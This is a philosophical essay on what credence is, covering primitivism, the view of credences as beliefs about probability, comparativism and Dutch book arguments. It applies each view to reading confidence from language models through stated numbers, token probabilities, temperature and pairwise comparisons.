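Eriksson and Hájek's best-known example is a Buddhist monk who has credences but no preferences. He looks across a valley at Mount Everest and believes that it is Everest and not K2. We can add that he is 70 per cent confident that the clouds will lift by noon. He doesn't care whether they do, or whether anything else happens, so he has no preference between bets. If we can coherently imagine him, it is a mistake to define credence in terms of preferences.

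The monk seems possible because belief and desire have different directions of fit, but this difference doesn't prove that a mind could have beliefs without desires. A belief should fit the world, so if the clouds are still there at noon, the monk should stop believing that they would lift. Someone who wants a tidy room and finds a messy one has made no mistake, and should change the room rather than the desire. Yet two things can go in opposite directions and still depend on each other, as buying and selling do, since nobody can buy unless somebody sells.

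Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends the link between credence and preference. He points out that people with ordinary desires can also share all their preferences and differ in their credences. In his view, the monk example refutes only the claim that a person's actual preferences at a given time determine her credences, and he doubts that many defenders of the link ever held that claim. He doesn't rely on the objection that even a monk would rather see suffering end than get a kick in the shins.

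Elliott restores the link between credence and preference by asking what people would prefer if their desires were different. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have no desires or preferences and wouldn't gain any preferences from new evidence. Suppose Zee's credence that the clouds will lift is .7 and Zed's is .4. Now suppose both came to want tea, with a utility of 10 for getting it and 0 for going without, and were offered a ticket that provides tea if the clouds lift. Zee would value the ticket at .7 × 10, or 7, and Zed would value it at 4.

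As with the puritan who won't gamble, we have to stipulate that the monks' credences would stay the same, which seems to presuppose that they have credences. Elliott answers by imagining a see-through robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An observer can recognise each state of a compartment by its appearance, without knowing what it represents. The observer keeps the belief compartment in one state, works out what the robot would prefer with each possible state of the desire compartment, and identifies the credences from the pattern of preferences. This is a good answer for the robot, but it works for a person or a language model only if we can find belief states that stay the same while the desires change.

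The monk example therefore doesn't prove primitivism. Elliott can grant the monk credences because the monk belongs to a species whose members normally have desires, and because his internal states would guide his choices if he had desires too. These reasons don't support granting credences to a system that has never had desires and can't acquire them. Elliott writes that a state without the right connection to preferences "just ain't partial belief", but a primitivist can allow that it might be.

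### Measuring what we can't define

Eriksson and Hájek think credence is a good candidate for a primitive because attempts to define it have failed, and because it is the foundation of what they consider our best theory of rational belief and decision. By contrast, we would gain nothing by treating bachelorhood as basic, since we can define a bachelor as an unmarried man. A good primitive should also be a notion that people can use without a definition. Lennertz (2025) notes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that we already have a practice of saying how confident people are and predicting how they will act.

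We can measure mass and length without defining them by the measurement. A grocer's scales measure mass, but we don't take mass to be whatever the scales show. On the Moon, a spring scale shows about a sixth of what it shows on Earth for the same object. We use what we know about how mass, gravity and springs are related to correct the reading, rather than conclude that the object has lost mass. A primitivist can similarly use Clara's betting prices to measure her credence, and correct them for loyalty or for the way she values money.

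Elliott also asks why numbers are appropriate for credence at all. Numbers suit mass because two one-kilogram weights together balance a two-kilogram weight. It is less obvious what makes a credence of .8 in one proposition twice a credence of .4 in another. Elliott's answer is that a ticket that pays a prize if the first proposition is true is worth four fifths of the prize to the believer, and a similar ticket on the second is worth two fifths. He thinks whatever justifies the numbers is probably part of what credence is.

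A primitivist could reply that balances help justify our scale for mass without being part of what mass is. But masses add up when we combine objects, whether or not anyone weighs them. The primitivist still has to find something about credences themselves that the numbers reflect.

### A system unlike us

Primitivism removes one obstacle to attributing credences to language models, because it doesn't require showing that they have preferences or anything at stake. A model with no preferences could still have credences, as the monk does.

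The drawback of primitivism is that it supplies no test for which systems have credences. We have to start from clear cases, mainly ourselves, and extend the notion to whatever seems similar enough. This works for other people but becomes uncertain for things less like us. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, discuss bees that go first to a place that has nectar nine times out of ten, and then to one that has it half the time. The bees behave as if they were more confident about the first place, but Moon and Jackson find it wrong to say that a bee has any degree of confidence. They attribute the behaviour to mechanisms that don't amount to opinions. Someone else might find it natural to say that the bee is confident, and primitivism offers no definition to settle the disagreement. Language models are harder still to judge, because their conversation resembles ours but they are built much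 less like us than bees are.

One remedy is to check whether independent signs of credence agree. Mercury, gas and electrical thermometers work differently, so their agreement is good evidence that they measure a real quantity. For a language model, the signs could include its stated confidence, its choices, its response to new evidence and a probe's reading.

The value of this agreement depends on how independent the signs are. Suppose each of three signs is four times as likely to indicate about .9 when the model has a high credence as when it doesn't. If the signs are independent, three such readings multiply the odds of a high credence by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of them copy the third, the three readings multiply the odds by only 4. A decision is such a copy if the model bases it on an estimate it has just written down. Researchers would therefore need choices that the model makes without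 first writing an estimate, and a probe that they haven't trained to predict the model's statements.

If the signs disagreed and nothing explained why, that would count against attributing a definite credence to the model. Agreement is less conclusive, because it shows that the signs have a common source but not that the source is a credence. The program that calculates the risk of kidney disease, for example, would give perfectly consistent reports and choices.

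The other remedy is to ask how much credences explain in a total theory of the model, one that covers how it takes in evidence, reasons, pursues any goals it has and produces text. This fits Eriksson and Hájek's own case for treating credence as basic, which appeals to the success of the theory built on it. The model's credences would need to explain things we hadn't used to identify them. Suppose we infer from a model's answers that it is unsure of one measurement in a bridge design. This might explain why it rechecks the calculations that use that measurement, and why it withdraws a conclusion when an engineer corrects the figure. It would count against attributing credences to the model if a simpler theory explained as much, such as one that mentions only a tendency to abstain, or if the theory with credences needed a new exception for every task.

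This remedy is better because it can also explain disagreement. If post-training pushes a model's answer probabilities towards 1 without changing its credences, a good theory will predict the mismatch, just as we expect a thermometer in direct sunlight to read too high. The theory can also distinguish the model from the kidney program, which can't take in a new kind of evidence.

A primitivist who took this approach would run much the same experiments as a functionalist but interpret them differently. A functionalist holds that guiding choices and responding to evidence are part of what makes a state a credence, while a primitivist treats them only as signs of one, so a state that doesn't do one of these things might still be a credence. A model without desires might therefore still have credences, but it is unclear how many such failures would be enough to conclude that a state isn't one.

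Elliott's functionalism can give a definite rule for what counts as a credence, while a primitivist has to rely on judgment. In a toy example, Elliott gives three roles weights of 3, 2 and 1, and requires a credence to fill roles with a total weight of at least 4. No state can then qualify without filling the first role, which he compares to the connection with preferences.

### Credence as a thought about probability

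A rival view defines credence in terms of belief. As Moon and Jackson formulate it, for Clara to have a credence of .7 in rain is for her to believe that rain is .7 likely. The number is part of what she believes, not a measure of how strongly she believes it. Vaguer credences are vaguer beliefs, so if she believes only that it might rain, she has some credence above zero. Moon holds this view and Jackson doesn't, but they defend it together because both think philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

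Lennertz defends a version of the view that uses evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a proposition. The probability can't be objective chance, as the example of the coin with two heads or two tails shows, and it can't be Clara's own credence, because the definition would then be circular.

The view is attractive partly because it handles complicated opinions easily. In Lennertz's example, Amy thinks it is 50 per cent likely that her package arrived if her postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost it. This is an ordinary belief with a complicated content if the probabilities are part of what she thinks, but it is much less clear what kind of attitude she has if credence is a strength of attitude. The view also explains why it sounds contradictory to say that Fred is confident it will rain but doesn't believe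 that rain is likely.

Elliott takes the opposite view. He is confident that he will never be a karaoke world champion, and he thinks this attitude is about his limited singing ability, not a probability. Keith Frankish objects that young children and animals can be more or less confident of things without having the concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that a child can think someone is *probably* at the mall, and that even a dog may think it *might* get a bone. This is plausible for the child, but we describe dogs so loosely that the dog example is weak evidence. Defining credence as a belief about probability also takes belief for granted, so we still need to know what makes a state of a language model a belief.

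### Evidence that Amy can't read

The inscrutable evidence argument is a common objection to the version that uses evidential probability. In Lennertz's example, which he adapts from Jason Konek, Amy knows that her package arrived if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She knows that a prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which. It seems reasonable for her to have a credence of .5 that the package arrived. But she also knows that the last digit follows from arithmetic, so she is sure that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. Since she doesn't believe that it is .5, her credence can't be that belief.

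Amy could find the answer in a minute. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. So 2^82,589,933 ends in 2, and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1. This means the package arrived. Until she works this out, she can't answer the question, even though her evidence settles it.

The view becomes circular if we try to save it by saying that Amy believes the evidential probability is .5 on average (½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½). The two weights of ½ express how confident she is that the evidential probability is 1 and that it is 0, and confidence is what the view was supposed to define.

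In reply to a similar case, Moon and Jackson say that a person's total evidence includes the fact that she can't tell which side the rest of it supports. Amy's total evidence then supports delivery and non-delivery equally, and she can believe that the probability is .5 after all. This reply requires a kind of probability on which a mathematical truth can be uncertain. Moon and Jackson intend this, since they say that someone who hasn't done the multiplication can call it very unlikely that 567 × 123 = 69,741, although it is true.

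But the axioms assign a probability of 1 to anything that must be true, so Moon and Jackson's reply undermines another possible advantage of the view, which Lennertz describes. If credences are beliefs about probability, they should obey the axioms because beliefs should be consistent, and claims about probability that violate the axioms are inconsistent. This explanation works only if the probabilities we have beliefs about obey the axioms.

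Lennertz prefers to distinguish belief from acceptance, following Michael Bratman. Accepting a claim means relying on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth. For example, we can accept Newton's laws to calculate where a water balloon will land, even if we believe Einstein's theory. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a restaurant tip. Her parking time is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, though she believes that $50 is wrong. Amy can similarly accept that delivery is 50 per cent likely, which explains why she would take an even bet on it and asks her neighbour to look for the package.

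Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is itself a credence. If it is, Amy has a credence of .5, and that credence is still a thought about probability. But people can accept things for practical reasons. An engineer who believes that a cable has a 1 per cent chance of failing might accept a figure of 10 per cent when she designs a bridge, to be safe. It would be odd to say that she now has a credence of .10.

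If acceptance isn't a credence, Amy doesn't have a credence of .5 and only acts as if she did. Lennertz leans towards this answer, but for a different reason. Someone might accept both that delivery is 45 per cent likely and that it is 55 per cent likely. For many purposes, such as deciding whether to call a neighbour, they would do the same thing on either figure, so it isn't clear that accepting both is irrational. If acceptances were credences, the view might therefore fail to explain why credences should obey the axioms.

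His preferred answer implies that anyone who knows that arithmetic settles whether 1,003 is prime, but hasn't done the calculation, has no intermediate credence about it. Yet ordinary speakers would say that such a person can be fairly confident, and so would researchers who measure confidence on mathematical questions.

### Ninety per cent and .6

If credences are thoughts about probability, a model can express its credence directly. Suppose it writes that Fincher is 90 per cent likely to have directed *Fight Club*. If that sentence expresses a thought the model has, the thought is the credence. The sentence gives both the proposition and the number, so we don't need a formula to convert token probabilities. On the other accounts, a model that writes "I am 90 per cent confident" is reporting on a separate state, and the report may be inaccurate. If credences are thoughts about probability,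 researchers should ask the model how likely a claim is, not how confident it is, since the second question is about the model.

But the sentence may not express any such thought. Like Sophia reading out the newspaper's forecast, a model can write "90 per cent" without thinking so, because such figures often follow such questions. Lennertz requires thoughts about probability to play the same part in decisions as credences do. So a model that has the thought should also act on it, treat the opposite as 10 per cent likely, and revise the figure if it learns that its evidence was faulty. A prompt that insists on a number may also lead a model merely to accept one, as Zelda accepted $50, and that number isn't a credence if acceptances aren't credences.

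Suppose a model consistently states that Fincher is 90 per cent likely to have directed the film, but when we ask whether he did, it gives "Yes" a probability of .6 and "No" .4. For a primitivist, both figures are measurements of the model's credence, and neither is the credence by definition. We need other evidence to tell which measurement to trust.

One test would be to offer fresh copies of the model a 75-cent ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film. An agent that wants money would expect to gain 15 cents if its credence were .9, and to lose 15 cents if it were .6. If the copies buy the ticket, and also write about Fincher's film without checking who directed it, .9 is the better estimate of the model's credence, and something else, such as odd wording, may have lowered the answer probability. If they refuse the ticket and look up the director, the model has probably picked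 up the 90 per cent from its training text. We could learn nothing from bets about a model without desires, but we could still examine its inferences.

If the other signs fit neither number and nothing explains why, a primitivist can't conclude that the model has no credence, because she has no definition of credence that the model fails to meet. She can only say that we have no good reason to attribute a credence to the model.

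On the rival view, the model's credence is .9 if it really has the thought it states, whatever its answer probability. Moon and Jackson distinguish a person's own attitudes from subpersonal states, such as the signals that make you pull your hand off a hot stove before you realise it is hot. A defender of the rival view could treat the answer probability as subpersonal too, because it is part of the machinery that selects words. It would then not conflict with the credence of .9, since only the credence would be an opinion.

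But the .6 also affects what the model does. If we sample its answers at temperature 1, it denies that Fincher directed the film in four runs out of ten. Someone who thought it 90 per cent likely that he did would rarely deny it, unless she wanted to mislead us. If the model also refuses to buy the ticket for 75 cents, although it otherwise tries to win money, we should doubt that it has that thought.

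The two views differ most when the two numbers are our only evidence. If we are satisfied that the model understands talk of likelihood, the rival view gives us some reason to accept the 90 per cent, as we normally accept what people tell us they think. A primitivist has no such reason until someone shows that the model's statements reliably indicate its credences.

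## Comparative confidence as more basic than numbers

Clara might find it easier to say whether she is more confident of rain or of a punctual train than to put a number on either. According to comparativism, such comparisons are more basic than numbers, and a figure such as .7 only describes a proposition's place in her ordering of propositions by confidence. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, argues that comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, unlike numerical degrees of belief.

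Stefánsson's view is a version of primitivism that takes "more confident than" as the basic notion. Savage instead defined greater confidence by preferences between bets. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) also starts from comparative judgments, but favours the realist view that preferences only measure them.

One reason to start from comparisons is that people often have no exact credences. In *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek gives the example of two claims about prices in 2025, that copper will cost more than £2 a pound and that nickel will cost more than £3. He has no opinion about which is more likely, not even that they are equally likely, and his evidence may not justify having one. If he had an exact credence in each claim, he would have to be more confident in one of them or equally confident in both.

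### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti proposed axioms for a rational ordering:

- Clara is more confident in a proposition that must be true than in one that can't be.
- She is at least as confident in any proposition as in an impossible one.
- If she is at least as confident in X as in Y, and in Y as in Z, she is at least as confident in X as in Z.
- For any X and Y, she is at least as confident in X as in Y, or in Y as in X. This is totality.
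- If Z excludes both X and Y, she is at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when she is at least as confident in "X or Z" as in "Y or Z". This is quasi-additivity.

Quasi-additivity is a version of the addition rule that doesn't use numbers. In another of Konek's examples, a car is behind one of three doors, a, b or c. If Clara is more confident that the car is behind a than behind b, she should also be more confident in "a or c" than in "b or c".

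An ordering that satisfies these axioms can fit many probability functions. Suppose Clara considers only rain and dry weather, and is more confident of rain. Every probability of rain above .5 and below 1 gives the same ordering, so .51 and .99 describe her equally well. Some richer orderings fit only one function. Suppose exactly one of four possibilities is true, Clara is equally confident in the last three, and she is as confident in the first as in "the second or the third". The four probabilities must then be 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

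### Five horses and Scott's repair

De Finetti conjectured that every ordering that satisfies his axioms fits at least one probability function. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959, with an example that needs only five basic possibilities. Suppose exactly one of five horses will win a race, and {1,3} means that the winner is horse 1 or horse 3. Writing "<" for "less confident in", Clara makes four judgments:

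{4} < {1,3}

{2,3} < {1,4}

{1,5} < {3,4}

{1,3,4} < {2,5}

If a probability function fitted these judgments, the probabilities on the left would add up to less than those on the right. But horses 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side, and horses 2 and 5 appear once on each, so the two sums are equal. Therefore no probability function fits the judgments.

We can check that de Finetti's axioms allow these judgments by giving the horses weights of 1.1, 2, 3.1, 4.1 and 6, and ranking every set of horses by its total weight. This ranking satisfies the axioms, because dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. It agrees with Clara's first three judgments but not with the fourth, since {2,5} weighs 8 and {1,3,4} weighs 8.3. No other set weighs between 8 and 8.3, so we can swap these two sets in the ranking without violating transitivity. The swap doesn't violate quasi-additivity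 either, because the two sets share no horse that we could remove from both, and together they contain all five, so there is no other horse to add to both.

The logician Dana Scott published a simpler version of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's repair in 1964. His axiom concerns two equally long lists of propositions that must contain the same number of truths. If Clara is at least as confident in each proposition on one list as in its partner on the other, then under the axiom, she can't be more confident in any of them than in its partner. Her judgments about the race violate this. Each side of her list contains two truths if horse 1 wins and one if horse 2 wins, and the numbers also match if any other horse wins. Yet she is more confident in every proposition on the right than in its partner on the left.

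Scott proved that, for finitely many propositions, an ordering fits a probability function exactly when it satisfies totality, the first two axioms above and his own axiom. These conditions imply the remaining axioms. For example, if Z excludes both X and Y, the lists "X; Y or Z" and "Y; X or Z" always contain the same number of true propositions. By Scott's axiom, if Clara is at least as confident in X as in Y, she can't be more confident in "Y or Z" than in "X or Z".

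*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) outlines the geometry behind the proof. Scott represents each proposition as a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every horse whose victory would make it true. Subtracting one proposition's row from the other's turns each comparison into a point. If the ordering satisfies the axiom, a flat surface separates the comparisons in which Clara is more confident in the first proposition from those in which she is equally confident in both, and the tilt of that surface gives each horse a probability.

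Scott's axiom is harder to grasp than transitivity, but it only requires us to count truths, so a comparativist can accept it without assuming that credences are numbers. Probabilism then becomes a claim about comparisons, as Stefánsson proposes. On this view, Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 is harmless because it leaves the ordering unchanged.

Konek's lack of opinion about copper and nickel violates totality. Comparativists who think this lack of opinion is rational can use a theorem that represents an ordering by a set of probability functions. A person is then at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when every function in the set makes X at least as probable as Y.

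### Whether order can ground "twice as confident"

We can say that Clara is twice as confident of one thing as of another, but an ordering of her confidence doesn't seem to contain this information. Similarly, the order in which runners finish a race doesn't show how many times faster one was than another. *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism* (Stefánsson 2017) argues that at least some comparativists can make sense of such claims about confidence.

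The usual explanation compares confidence with length. A plank is twice as long as a ruler if it is as long as two copies of the ruler laid end to end. Similarly, suppose r and s exclude each other, and Clara is as confident in each of them as in q. If she is as confident in p as in "r or s", she is twice as confident in p as in q. With a fair die, for example, she is twice as confident in rolling "1 or 2" as in rolling 3.

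Elliott (2025), in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, takes credence to be a real psychological quantity and argues that some of its ratios depend on preferences as well as on the ordering. Suppose Clara and Sophia are both more confident of rain than of dry weather. Clara is indifferent between a benefit worth 1 unit of utility if it rains and one worth 3 units if it is dry. If she maximises expected utility, then

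cr(rain) × 1 = cr(dry) × 3

and her credence in rain is .75. Sophia wants 9 units in dry weather for each unit in rain, so her credence in rain is .9. Clara is three times as confident of rain as of dry weather and Sophia is nine times as confident, but their orderings of the two are the same.

A comparativist can reply that Clara's and Sophia's orderings would differ if they also had opinions about coins. Clara would be as confident of rain as of at least one head in two fair tosses, which has a probability of .75, while Sophia would be more confident of rain. A single toss wouldn't distinguish their orderings, because if they think the coin and the weather are unrelated, both would be more confident of rain than of heads, and more confident of "rain and heads" than of dry weather.

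This reply works for anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* points out that such a person's ordering alone is always rich enough to fix every ratio. The paper therefore proves a different theorem, in which preferences can determine a unique probability function even when several fit the ordering.

The reply is less convincing for people who have no opinions about coins. A comparativist could say that Clara and Sophia are equally confident of rain in that case, and that Sophia demands more in dry weather because benefits matter less to her when it is dry. But if benefits matter equally to both of them in all weather, they must differ in confidence in a way that their orderings don't capture. Elliott's argument is a good reason to doubt that credence is only an ordering, though it doesn't show that ratios always depend on preferences.

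The comparison with length also needs an ordering that satisfies quasi-additivity, and people's orderings often don't. For example, someone may be more confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. We can still ask whether they are much more confident or only slightly more confident, but we can't answer that by counting copies.

### Temperature and the order of answers

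Comparativism has an obvious attraction for language models. Changing the temperature changes the probability of "Yes", but the order of the model's answers may stay the same. If the model can only answer "Yes" or "No", its credence on the normalised rule is

cr(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x(Yes) − x(No)) / T))

where x is a token's logit and T is the temperature. This is the logistic function, which always rises with the difference between the logits. If the difference is 2 for one question and 1 for another, the credences are .88 and .73 at a temperature of 1, and .73 and .62 at a temperature of 2. The first question stays ahead at every temperature.

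The order can also fit a probability function even when the numbers break the probability rules. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives .2 to horse 1 winning, .3 to horse 2 winning, and .5 to "horse 1 or horse 2". These numbers satisfy the addition rule. At temperature 2 they become about .33, .40 and .50, which violates it. The order is the same, so a comparativist can say that the model's confidence hasn't changed and that temperature 1 merely gives the more convenient description.

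This advantage can disappear when a model has several ways to say yes. Suppose that on question A it has four affirmative tokens, each with a logit of 0, and one negative token with a logit of 1. On question B it has one affirmative token with a logit of 0.3 and one negative token with a logit of 0. The normalised rule gives these credences:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | .60 | .35 |
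| Question B | .57 | .65 |

So A ranks higher at temperature 1 and B at 0.5. If n affirmative tokens share the same logit, x(yes), and there is one negative token, the logarithm of the odds is

ln(n) + (x(yes) − x(no)) / T

The temperature affects the second term but not the first. For A the sum is 1.39 − 1/T, and for B it is 0.3/T. The two sums are equal when T is about 0.94, so a small drop from temperature 1 can reverse the order.

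Counting only "Yes" and "No" would keep the order the same at every temperature, but the order could still be wrong. If only one of A's four affirmative tokens counted, A's credence at temperature 1 would fall from .60 to .27, and A would rank below B at every temperature. A comparativist who reads confidence from token probabilities therefore still needs a reason to prefer one temperature, such as the earlier argument that temperature 1 is the only one at which the number of synonyms sharing the probability of assent makes no difference.

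### Asking a model which answer it is surer of

Researchers can avoid relying on token probabilities by asking a model to make the comparison itself. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, did this with five models from 2023 and 2024, using 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets. Each model first answered the questions. The researchers then showed it pairs of questions with its own answers and asked which question it was more confident of having answered correctly. They compared each question with up to 15 others chosen at random.

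They turned the choices into scores with three methods for ranking players from the results of their games. One of these, the Bradley-Terry method, gives each question a score s and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

If one question has four times the score of another, the model should choose it 80 per cent of the time. The method finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

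The researchers compared these rankings with two kinds of stated confidence. In one, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. In the other, it did this 15 times, and a formula combined the answers and numbers. The main measure was how accurate the model would be if it could skip its least confident answers, averaged over every proportion of questions it might answer. The table gives the advantage of pairwise comparison in percentage points:

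| Model | Over one stated number | Over 15 stated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Part of the gain over a single number probably comes from finer distinctions. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 stated a confidence of .9 for half the questions in 12 datasets, so those questions were tied. Fifteen comparisons can separate questions that share the same rounded number. Comparing against 15 stated numbers is fairer, and the gain is then small for every model except Llama. The researchers also used the best of the three ranking methods for each model. With Elo, the method used to rank chess players, the gain for Gemini would have been slightly negative.

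Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairwise comparison again did much better than a single stated number, with an average score of .753 against .645. But the method that used 15 stated numbers had an average score of .741, and it beat pairwise comparison for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude.

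In another test, GPT-4o was asked to choose the harder of two questions without seeing its answers. Its score on the main measure fell from 87.2 to 81.9 per cent, below the 84 per cent for a single stated number. The comparisons therefore depended partly on the answers, but a general sense of which questions are hard accounted for much of their success. Asking GPT-4o to explain its choices lowered the score slightly, from 87.2 to 86.8 per cent.

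*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tested another kind of comparison on small Llama models, as part of a method for answering questions whose options combine several claims. Multiple-choice questions that paired a claim with its opposite gave better results overall than separate true-or-false questions, repeated sampling or stated confidence from 0 to 10. But this format shows only which of the two the model rates as more likely, so it reveals less about a confidence ordering than comparing different questions does.

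### Whether the choices form an ordering

A useful ranking doesn't show that the model has an ordering, because these methods produce a ranking from any set of choices. Suppose a model is surer of its answer to question A than to B, surer of B than of C, and surer of C than of A. Bradley-Terry would give all three the same score, which would hide the circularity. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular preferences but don't report how often these occurred. Mazeika and colleagues found low rates of circular choice, but they studied what models prefer, so we can't infer from their results whether comparisons of confidence are transitive.

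The order of the questions may also matter, because a model that tended to choose the first question would look more confident in whatever came first. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report a test for this, but studies of other comparisons guard against it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* presents every pair in both orders and labels the options with random letters. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), which asks models to compare the quality of texts, averages the verdicts from the two orders because they can differ.

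The second of these studies also uses a count that could reveal circles in judgments of confidence. Each item gains a point for every comparison it wins and loses a point for every one it loses. If five items form a perfect ranking, their totals are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Circles and ties pull the totals closer together, so the distance from the perfect sequence helps to estimate how many choices are errors.

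These experiments can't test quasi-additivity or Scott's axiom, even if the resulting ranking is transitive, because their questions aren't logically related. A researcher could instead give a model information about five horses and ask it to compare sets of possible winners. If the model made the same four judgments as Clara, in both orders and in several wordings, no probability function would fit its ordering. The researcher should ask which outcome is more likely rather than which answer the model is surer of, so that the model doesn't have to judge its own reliability.

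### Better ranking and what is basic

Even if pairwise comparison turned out to be the best way to find out how confident a model is, that wouldn't make comparisons more basic than degrees. Most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier more reliably than they can estimate either weight in kilograms, yet each suitcase has its own mass whether or not anyone compares them. Similarly, a model might have a graded state for each answer and be able to compare these states, but not easily convert them into percentages. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models' training data may lack good examples of how to state confidence, which would explain the results without making comparison basic.

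Experiments on a model's activations could help decide whether its comparisons are more basic than a graded state of confidence. Researchers could process each question and its answer separately, so that the model has nothing to compare, and train a probe to assign each answer a single value. If these values predicted which answer the model chose in new pairs, the model would probably have a graded state before it makes any comparison. Researchers could then use steering to test whether that state causes the choices. If raising the state for one answer made the model choose that answer over many others, the comparisons would depend on the state. If the model instead formed a new judgment for each pair, and no single value per answer predicted its choices, it would be better to treat comparisons as basic.

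A comparativist could accept that a model has a graded state and still deny that its numbers mean anything beyond their order. Refuting this would require showing that the sizes of the differences between the numbers also matter. Suppose two models rank the same answers identically, but one accepts much longer odds on its top answer. If nothing else about the models explained this, they would differ in confidence as Clara and Sophia do, and we couldn't tell from their rankings of those answers alone.

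## Whether incoherent numbers can still be credences

Suppose Clara would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 40 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar, because exactly one ticket will pay. She loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Read as probabilities, her prices add up to more than 1, which violates the probability axioms. Language models often give numbers that violate them too. Whether such numbers can be credences depends on how closely credences must follow the axioms.

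### The Dutch book argument

The argument that rational credences obey the axioms has four premises:

1. Someone with a credence of .8 in rain should regard 80 cents as a fair price for the dollar ticket, whether she is buying or selling.
2. If she regards each of several bets as fair, she should regard the whole set as fair.
3. If her credences violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money whatever happens.
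4. It is irrational to regard a set of bets as fair if it is certain to lose.

It follows that credences which violate the axioms are irrational.

The claim that a losing set always exists is a theorem, and we can prove it one axiom at a time. If Clara's credence in some proposition is −.1, she will pay someone 10 cents to take a ticket on it, and she may have to pay out a dollar as well. If her credence in something that must be true is .9, she will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then owe a dollar. For the addition rule, suppose A and B exclude each other and cr(A) + cr(B) is greater than cr(A or B). A bookie sells her a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from her a ticket on "A or B". If either happens, she collects a dollar and owes a dollar, so she always loses

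cr(A) + cr(B) − cr(A or B)

If the sum is too small instead of too large, the bookie reverses every trade.

Credences are coherent if at least one probability function fits them all. De Finetti's theorem says that credences in finitely many propositions are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherence protects Clara because every bet at her prices has an expected profit of zero under the probability function that fits them. Any set of these bets also has an expected profit of zero, so it can't be certain to lose, because a certain loss would make the expected profit negative.

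The first premise doesn't identify credences with betting prices, so the puritan, who can regard a price as fair and still refuse to bet, isn't a counterexample to it. The premise about sets of bets is more open to doubt. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that two things can be worth more or less together than separately, as a left and a right shoe are. Clara might therefore value each ticket as she does and still refuse to pay $1.20 for the pair. Schick's point seems right for shoes but less plausible for small sums of money, because the ticket on dry weather pays the same dollar in the same circumstances whether or not she also holds the ticket on rain.

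Alan Hájek raised a different objection in 2005. Clara is as willing to sell at her prices as to buy, so a generous stranger could buy both tickets from her. She would collect $1.20, pay out $1 and gain 20 cents whatever the weather. Her violation of the axioms therefore makes a sure gain possible as well as a sure loss, and it is unclear why only the loss should count.

Hájek also supplied the main reply, which is to consider all the bets a person regards as fair *or better than fair*. Suppose Sophia has coherent credences of .7 in rain and .3 in no rain. If someone offers her the two tickets for 60 and 20 cents, she buys both and is sure to make 20 cents. Coherence therefore still allows her sure gains. It also protects her, unlike Clara, from sure losses, because no set of bets that she regards as fair or favourable can guarantee a loss.

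Most people never meet a bookie who knows all their prices, so the danger of losing money can't be the whole reason to be coherent. Ramsey's reason was that an incoherent person's choices depend on how someone presents the options to her. The two tickets together pay exactly a dollar, yet Clara values them at a total of $1.20 when she considers them separately.

Another argument for the axioms, which doesn't involve bets, comes from a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998. Hofweber and colleagues rely on this argument when they discuss language models. It uses the quadratic score, which adds up squared errors, to measure how far credences are from the truth. If it rains, Clara's credences of .8 and .4 have a total error of .04 + .16, or .20, and Sophia's have .09 + .09, or .18. If it stays dry, the totals are 1.00 and .98. Sophia is closer to the truth either way, and Joyce proved that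 for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever happens. The result depends on squaring the distances, since with plain distances Clara and Sophia would tie at .6 in rain and 1.4 in dry weather. But plain distance rewards exaggeration, which is a good reason not to use it.

### What conjunction errors show

Both are arguments that incoherent credences are irrational, which presupposes that such credences are possible. On some theories, they aren't. Savage's theorem assigns credences only to people whose preferences fit a probability function, and Matta and colleagues define a model's credence as something that obeys the axioms. If coherence is part of what credence is, Clara's .8 and .4 can't both be credences.

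Human conjunction errors are a good test of this view. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so no probability function can make the second more likely than the first.

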